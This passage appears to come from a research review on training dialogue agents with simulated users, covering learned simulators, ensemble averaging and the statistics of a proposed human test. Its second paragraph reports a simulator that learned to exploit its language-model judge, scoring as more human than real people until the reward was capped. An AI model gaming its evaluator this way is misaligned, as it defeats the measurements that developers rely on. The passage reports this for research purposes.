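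Wang, Yuan and colleagues likewise trained their simulator on human conversations, so that it would ask for clarification, hold to its goal and sometimes be stubborn. Agents trained with it did better on several dialogue tasks than agents trained with a prompted simulator. The method is limited by its data. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator learned from people who talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so it has to extrapolate in conversations with an agent that behaves very differently from those models. A developer could end such conversations with a low score, as the halting rule for robots does, or retrain the simulator on real conversations with the new agent, as in policy-aware simulator learning.

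A simulator trained against a judge can learn to exploit that judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator when a language-model judge thought its reply, rather than a real person's, was the human one. The judge scored replies from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning it couldn't tell. In early runs, the simulator learned to score well above 4, so the judge rated it as more human than actual humans. They therefore gave no extra reward for scores above 5. In a test, 360 people took the simulator's chat replies for the real ones 57% of the time (±5) and its Reddit comments 50% of the time. These were single replies, and a whole conversation is harder to fake. On another benchmark, which used full conversations, a language-model judge could still tell MIMESIS from people about 89% of the time.

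### When averaging was enough

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, found that averaging over simulators can be enough, without any pessimism. They consider a developer choosing the settings of an algorithm that will keep learning after deployment. The usual method fits one simulator to past data and picks the setting that does best in it. Their method resamples the data many times, fits a simulator to each version, and picks the setting with the best average result across the simulators.

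Their theory covers an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between two options with noisy rewards. A parameter θ controls how much it explores, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the better option. If the noise has variance σ², regret over T rounds grows like T^(1 − θ/σ²) when θ is below σ², but only like log T when θ is at or above it. When θ is half of σ², regret grows like √T, which is about 71 for 5,000 rounds, while log T is about 8.5 (ignoring constants). Exploring too little therefore increases regret much more than exploring too much.

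Averaging over plausible simulators accounts for this asymmetry. Suppose a bold setting loses 10 points in four simulators and 200 in a fifth, while a careful one loses 30 in each. The average loss is 48 for the bold setting and 30 for the careful one, so averaging favours the careful one. In simulations with only 25 past observations, averaging led to more exploration than using a single simulator, and its regret was lower and less variable. Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the average equals the single simulator's score plus a term that depends on how sharply performance curves as the simulator's parameters change, so averaging penalises settings that do well only if the simulator is exactly right.

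Guo and colleagues assume that the past data come from the same environment as the deployment, so their simulators differ only because the data are limited, and the differences vanish as data accumulate. Language models that play users differ from people systematically, which is the most important difference between the two settings. Averaging the three frontier models on τ-bench would still have overrated the agent by about 20 points. The algorithm Guo and colleagues study also keeps learning from real rewards and can recover from a poor start, while an agent with fixed weights keeps the habits it learned in simulation. Choosing among a few settings also gives far less opportunity for exploitation than training an agent over hundreds of steps.

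### The missing test on people

No published study seems to have trained or chosen agents by their worst result across several simulated users and then tested them on people, though one may have appeared recently. Suh and colleagues tested on people but trained each assistant with a single simulator. Phan and colleagues used a panel of nine simulated users, but their comparisons of trained agents didn't involve people.

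An older experiment had a similar design. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) trained each restaurant-search system with one of two simulators. From the systems trained with each simulator, it selected the one that did best on the first simulator and the one that did best on the second. People recruited online then held 250 conversations with each of the four selected systems. The experiment always selected systems by a single simulator's score, never by the lower of the two.

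A direct test would train the same agent in three ways: with one simulator, with a random mixture of simulators, and with whichever simulator currently gives the lowest average outcome. People would then compare the results. The test would have to be large. At the precision of Suh and colleagues' study, a 3-point advantage for the agent trained in the third way would fall within the margin of error, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly three times as many comparisons as that study used.
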